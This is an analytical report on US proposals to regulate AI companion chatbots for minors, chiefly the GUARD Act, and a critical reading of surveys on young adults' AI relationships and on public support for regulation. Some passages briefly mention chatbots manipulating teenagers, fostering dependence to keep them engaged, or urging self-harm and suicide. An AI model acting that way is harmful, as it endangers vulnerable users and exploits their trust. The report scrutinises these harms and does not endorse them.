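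Age checks also affect adults. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warns that millions of Americans lack current ID or an account at a major bank, and that others may give up a lawful service to protect their privacy. Supporters reply that a weaker check would not keep children out. Senator Tom Cotton said "proper age verification" was needed to keep minors away from explicit AI content, according to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*, from Senator Hawley's office. Grok's sexual setting asked only for a year of birth, which is the kind of weak check supporters want to prevent.

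The amended bill reduces the burden somewhat by letting companies rely on an age check that an app store or device maker has already done. Toscano proposed similar app store checks in 2025. ITIF would instead have parents mark a child's device and require apps to respect the setting, so adults would not need an age check. That is better for privacy, but it protects only children whose parents turn the setting on.

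ITIF complains that the GUARD Act gives parents no way to permit a companion and treats a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old alike. EFF gives the example of a parent deployed in the military who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. Conservatives are divided over parental consent. The Washington Examiner's *False GUARD* calls the bill an attack on "the sovereignty of the family", which is close to Toscano's language about parental authority.

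Supporters answer that parents cannot supervise what they do not see. According to Senator Hawley's office, Senator James Lankford said parents should not have to guess whether a chatbot is manipulating or endangering their children. Raine's parents read his chats only after his death, and signing a consent form for homework help would not have warned them. Toscano has backed both parental approval for app downloads and legal limits that do not depend on parents.

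Other senators prefer to keep parents involved. A bill from Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz would let parents set time limits and switch off rewards. Andy Kim and Jon Husted would combine parental safeguards with a ban on romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Their bill would address Toscano's objection to chatbot romance, but a child could still have an AI friend with a parent's permission.

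A different criticism is that the bill restricts too little. In *AI Chatbots for Kids Should Act Like Tools, Not Friends*, published in The Fulcrum, Allie Maloney of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that banning companions would not protect children from general-purpose chatbots with human-like habits. She wanted every chatbot to default to a "non-personified" setting for users under 18, without features such as expressed emotions and small talk.

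Supporters of the GUARD Act are also concerned about general-purpose chatbots. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI* cites a boy's relationship with ChatGPT as a reason to pass the bill. The amended definition could cover such a relationship because it no longer depends on what the chatbot was made for. EFF fears that the definition could even cover a customer-service chatbot that sympathizes with an angry caller. The exclusion for narrow-purpose chatbots should exempt many customer-service chatbots, but not a chatbot that can discuss anything.

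### A homework chatbot that becomes a confidant

Suppose a 15-year-old uses a general-purpose chatbot for algebra. As long as it only helps with homework, the GUARD Act does not require the company to check her age. She would still see the notices that the chatbot is an AI system and does not provide psychological services.

After a few weeks she mentions that her friends have stopped speaking to her. The chatbot responds warmly, and the next evening it asks how school went. Soon she is telling it things she does not tell her parents. She is making emotional disclosures, and the chatbot's replies arguably simulate a sustained relationship. That would be enough to make it an AI companion, even though it has no name or character and never flirts.

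The company could argue that a few sympathetic replies do not turn a homework tool into a companion. The bill does not specify how many would, or whether the same chatbot can be a companion for one user and a tool for another. The attorney general could issue regulations to clarify this, but could not add requirements the bill does not authorize.

If the definition applies, the company could verify every user's age and shut out minors, but the girl would then lose her algebra help. Or it could stop the chatbot from acting as a confidant for anyone it has not verified as an adult. She would keep the homework tool, and the result would resemble Maloney's default setting. Washington State's companion law exempts tools used specifically for education, so it might not cover a dedicated tutoring app that behaved like a friend. The GUARD Act has no such exemption.

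If the chatbot turned sexual or urged her to hurt herself, the criminal provisions would apply whether or not it was a companion. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the company knew of the behavior or recklessly disregarded it. Her parents could not sue under the Act, though they could bring state-law claims as the Raines did.

The measures Toscano proposed in September 2025 would avoid the argument over definitions. Under a duty of loyalty, whatever kind of chatbot it was, a court would ask whether the company made it so attentive for the girl's benefit or to keep her talking. A right to sue would let her parents bring the case themselves if she were harmed. The threat of lawsuits might make companies more careful, but a family would usually sue only after the harm. An age limit could prevent the attachment from forming, if her homework chatbot counted as a companion under the law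 in time.

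## What Toscano's surveys asked and what they found

Since 2024, Toscano has co-written reports on at least five surveys about AI. Two asked young adults about AI friends or partners, and the others asked voters or parents what lawmakers and schools should do. Every respondent was an adult, so none of the surveys includes a child's own account of using a chatbot.

### Openness to AI friends and partners in 2024

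Between May 20 and June 7, 2024, the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,384 Americans aged 18 to 39. It then narrowed this group to a sample of 2,000 that matched the wider age group on gender, age, race and education. *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships* (Wang and Toscano, 2024) reports that 1% already had an AI friend, another 10% were open to having one, and 57% were uncomfortable with the idea or opposed it. The rest had mixed feelings or weren't sure.

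YouGov asked about romance only among people who were neither married nor living with a partner. Of these, 7% were open to an AI romantic partner, including the fewer than 1% who already had one, and 71% were uncomfortable or opposed.

The report's subtitle featured a bigger number, the 25% of young adults who believed that AI partners could replace real-life romance. The figure came from a question about how likely it was that AI girlfriends and boyfriends "have the potential to replace" real relationships. Someone horrified by the prospect could still answer "very likely", and the question did not specify how many relationships AI would replace. In their essay for the Institute for Family Studies, Bailey and Toscano came close to treating the answers as a forecast when they considered what would follow if these young people "are correct that we are heading toward" such a future.

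Wang and Toscano also put a lot of weight on the 1% of respondents who had an AI friend, about 20 people in a sample of 2,000. They saw this as the beginning of a world in which humans "engage romantically with machines", although these respondents had reported friendship rather than romance.

Among people who watched pornography daily, 21% were open to an AI friend or had one, compared with 8% of those who rarely or never watched it. Among unpartnered people, 64% of those with incomes under $40,000 rejected an AI romance, compared with more than 80% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. This income gap is consistent with Toscano's argument that AI companions will find more customers in poorer communities, but it is a difference in attitudes, not use.

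In February 2025, the Institute for Family Studies (IFS) published a second analysis of the same data, *Young Adults From Intact Families Are Less Comfortable With AI Relationships*. It compared people whose parents were married when they were 16 with everyone else. Those with married parents were more likely to oppose AI friendships (61% versus 52%) and, among people without a partner, AI romance (75% versus 66%). IFS had also expected those with married parents to be the least open to AI companions, but it found no meaningful difference in openness or use, and the others were more often unsure.

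Adults from homes without married biological parents objected less to AI companions but were no more likely to want one. This weakens Toscano and Hayden's claim that children from such homes are "especially at risk".

### "Secret Soulmates" and couples

Willoughby and colleagues surveyed 2,431 adults aged 18 to 30 who were dating seriously, engaged or married. The research firm Qualtrics recruited them from online survey panels, with quotas for sex, region and race. The researchers screened out suspected bots and people who failed attention checks. These quotas do not make panel members typical in how much time they spend online. This matters because Wang and Toscano had found that people who spent more of their free time online were more open to AI friends.

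The best-known result is that 15% of respondents regularly chatted with an AI romantic companion. Another 34% had tried it at some point. The researchers asked whether respondents had ever chatted with an AI companion "that acts like a committed romantic partner", on a four-point scale from "never" to "often". "Regularly" means they picked "often", which the researchers believed, based on other surveys, meant at least once a month. The most common platform was ChatGPT, so many of these "companions" were a general-purpose chatbot playing the role of a partner.

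The gap between this 15% and the 1% from 2024 does not show that use rose sharply, because the two surveys measured different things in different groups. In the earlier survey, people from a broader age group were asked whether they had an AI friend, and those who were married or cohabiting were not asked about AI romance. The later one covered only people with partners, and it counted conversations. Someone who often flirts with ChatGPT might never describe it as a friend. A closer comparison is a Gallup survey cited by Willoughby and colleagues, in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month.

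The results on relationship quality compare two unequal groups. One was the 9% of the sample, about 220 people, who often chatted and often role-played with AI romantic companions. The other was everybody else, including people who used them less often. After adjusting for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance, the researchers estimated the chance that someone in each group had a high-quality relationship:

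| Measure | Heavy users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| High stability | 28% | 42% |
| High-quality communication | 74% | 82% |
| High satisfaction | 57% | 49% |

Willoughby and colleagues wrote that heavy use lowered the likelihood of a stable relationship by 46%. That figure is the fall in the odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. The odds of a stable relationship were about 0.39 for heavy users (28.2 divided by 71.8) and 0.74 for everyone else (42.4 divided by 57.6). For heavy users, the likelihood was 14 percentage points lower, a reduction of about a third. The wording is more misleading for communication, where a reported 40% decrease in likelihood corresponds to a difference between 82% and 74%. Toscano, Willoughby and Carroll repeated both figures in *Simulated Soulmates*, their Institute for Family Studies article for general readers.

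The researchers acknowledged that they could not show cause and effect, but a heading in their summary reads "Secret soulmates decrease the stability of real-life relationships". The OECD's *AI Chatbot Romances Undermine Real-Life Relationships Among Young Adults* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the international economic organization's incident monitor, also presents the link as causal in its title. It describes all of the 1 in 7 as having secret interactions, but in the survey 30% of regular users said their partner knew nothing about the interactions and another 25% said their partner knew only part. These two groups make up about 8% of the sample.

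The finding on satisfaction fits poorly with Toscano's view. In their article, he and his co-authors said it was likely due to a "false and temporary sense of happiness", but the survey did not test that explanation. In the full report, heavy users were more satisfied only with physical intimacy, and they also had sex with their partners more often. People with a strong interest in sex might have more of it with their partners and also seek it from chatbots, which would explain the result at least as well.

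Some figures also differ between the report's summary and its main text, and need correcting or explaining. The share of regular users who found it easier to talk about their feelings with an AI companion than with people is 68% in the summary and 88% in the main text. The share who wished their partner behaved more like the AI is 50% in one and 60% in the other. The article for general readers uses the lower figures.

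### Support for new laws

Toscano and Burchfiel's September 2025 poll for the Institute for Family Studies produced much more lopsided results. YouGov asked 2,000 voting-age Americans whether they agreed that companies should be "PROHIBITED" from deploying chatbots that engage in sexual conversations with minors. About nine in ten agreed, including 96% of Trump voters and 93% of Harris voters. Among Trump voters, 88% supported a right to sue and 92% supported a duty of loyalty, compared with 95% and 93% of Harris voters.

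These questions made it easy to agree. The answer options ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" with no middle position, and at most four people gave no opinion on each question. Agreeing always meant supporting more regulation, and some people tend to agree with any survey statement. This probably matters little for sexual chatbots, which hardly anyone would defend offering to children, but it matters more for the duty of loyalty, an idea few people have considered. The question about it compared the duty to those of doctors and lawyers without mentioning any drawbacks.

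Toscano tested the findings again in January 2026 with Lyman Stone, who directs an IFS initiative on birth rates. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) used a different polling company and new questions. They surveyed almost 6,200 people, including large samples from six states, so the national percentages are based on fewer answers. The report does not name the polling company, give the interview dates or print the full questionnaire.

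Support for holding companies responsible was lower than before but still high. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children. When asked about specific cases, 70% favored major financial penalties for a company whose AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, but 43% wanted such penalties for giving a student incorrect study help. Some of the support in the graver cases may therefore reflect a general dislike of AI companies. In the same survey, 71% of voters described AI as concerning or a big threat.

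Toscano and Stone said they had tried to make the survey "definitively unbiased", and noted that some respondents accused it of favoring AI. But they had not systematically classified respondents' comments, and people who feel strongly are more likely to comment. One parent wrote that ChatGPT had "brainwashed our teen". Toscano and Stone mentioned this when arguing that a growing number of Americans seem to have firsthand experience of chatbots destroying lives. A comment in a single survey cannot show that such experiences are becoming more common.

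The January survey also included an experiment. Each respondent considered a Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position on AI, and said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters favored candidates who would make companies liable for harming children. Random assignment makes this better evidence than asking voters whether AI matters to them, but Toscano and Stone warned against taking people's predictions about their own votes too literally.

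### Should children have AI companions at all?

The answers change when the question is about friendship rather than sex. In January 2026, 63% of registered voters opposed children having AI friends or companions, 30% thought they were all right if they did not replace human friends, and 7% saw them as a solution to childhood loneliness. These groups total 100%, so the 23% who would allow exceptions must be among the 63%. That leaves about 40% who opposed AI companions for children outright, or just under half if the 23% is a share of opponents rather than of all voters.

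Toscano and Stone called the result "overwhelming support for blocking and restricting access". The result shows overwhelming support for some limit, since even the 30% attached a condition, but only the outright opponents of access clearly share the GUARD Act's position.

In another question from the same survey, 48% said it was mostly or totally false that chatbots "can be good friends and companions for children", and 8% said it was true. People could also answer that they were unsure or not familiar with AI companions, and more than four in ten did, compared with almost none in September.

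A poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that also campaigns for AI regulation, falls between these results. It surveyed more than 2,000 registered voters in February 2025. MacKenzie reports in *Voters Alarmed by AI Chatbots’ Impacts, Polling Finds* that 82% agreed that under-16s should be barred from chatbots designed for romantic or erotic relationships.

| Question | Who answered | Restrictive answer |
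|---|---|---|
| Prohibit chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors | Adults, September 2025 | About 90% |
| Bar under-16s from romantic or erotic chatbots | Voters, February 2025 | 82% |
| Oppose children having AI companions, with or without exceptions | Voters, January 2026 | 63% |
| Oppose children having AI companions outright | Voters, January 2026 | About 40% |

The first two results support Toscano's narrower demand for a ban on sexual chatbots for minors, but they are much weaker evidence about friendly companions. His broader proposal of March 2025, to take AI romantic companions off the market for adults too, also has some support. According to MacKenzie, 61% of voters said it was unacceptable for companies to offer AI romantic companions, though some of those voters may not want a ban.

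Someone can support keeping children away from a chatbot without supporting every way of doing so. None of the four questions in September mentioned age verification, so a respondent could back the ban without considering whether adults should have to show ID. Toscano and Stone did ask about age checks for pornography sites, but people may feel differently about proving their age to use a chatbot that also helps them with work.

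### The choice between companies and children

In the September 2025 poll's remaining question, respondents chose whether Congress should put first stopping states from passing AI laws "that could burden tech companies and slow industry growth" or passing guardrails to protect children from harms "such as addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide". Ninety percent chose protecting children, including 89% of Trump supporters and 95% of Harris voters.

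YouGov showed the two options in random order to avoid favoring either by position, but their content favored one side. One option mentioned benefits only to companies, while the other named children and some of the worst things that could happen to them. Supporters of federal preemption argue that a patchwork of state rules would hold the country back in its competition with China. Toscano and Burchfiel described this concern in their article but did not include it in the question.

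Congress could also protect children while preempting state laws, as in the Trump administration's proposal to trade age verification for preemption. A voter who wanted a single set of national rules could still put children's safety first, so the result does not justify the article's conclusion that voters "clearly do not want Congress blocking states".

Other IFS surveys provide better evidence for that conclusion. Toscano and Stone cite polls from June and November 2025, each of 1,000 people, which found clear majorities against preemption, by about three to one. In their own survey, 62% said states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home. The results of the experiment with candidates were more mixed. Republican voters nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who supported preemption, but those in the states Trump won by the largest margins disliked them.

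### Parents and AI in schools

For Toscano's most recent survey, YouGov questioned 2,000 parents of school-age children in July 2026. Hayden and colleagues reported that 75% supported a policy "to pause the introduction of AI into schools" and 25% opposed it. The full results came out in November. Terry (2026) reported in *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools* that 56% of parents wanted schools to block students' use of AI completely, and another quarter wanted schools to reduce it.

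The National Parents Union, an advocacy group, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from its own polls. In its *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026), only 1 in 8 parents said schools should stay away from AI altogether. While 71% supported banning students from using chatbots during the school day, 77% wanted schools to teach students to use AI effectively, so many parents evidently want both. "Pause", "block" and "stay away" mean different things, since a pause can end and a school that bans chatbots can still teach students about them.

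The two organizations' findings are closer on safety. In another National Parents Union survey, of 1,511 public-school parents in February 2026, 8 in 10 wanted more guardrails on AI for their children (Vilcarino, 2026, *How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?*). In May, 90% said the law should require chatbots to alert parents when a child asks about harmful behavior. Unlike the GUARD Act's ban on companions, that requirement would let children keep using the chatbot.

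### Independent surveys of use

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on the definition. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) classed 27% of American adults who use the internet, and 36% of those aged 18 to 29, as companion users. Their survey, which YouGov carried out for Elon University in May 2026, counted people who use AI for emotional or social purposes. That can include asking ChatGPT how to handle an argument with a friend, which is very different from having an AI girlfriend, so these figures neither confirm nor contradict the 15% in "Secret Soulmates".

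A Gallup study surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, some of them minors, in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion, according to Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. These users reported more loneliness, but about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI or AI made them lonelier, nor whether AI companionship was replacing human relationships or adding to them.

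Other studies have surveyed both American teenagers and parents about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed teenagers and parents of 13- to 17-year-olds, and Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed children aged 12 to 17 and parents. In the Common Sense survey, children were more optimistic about AI than parents, but both groups saw a need for safeguards.
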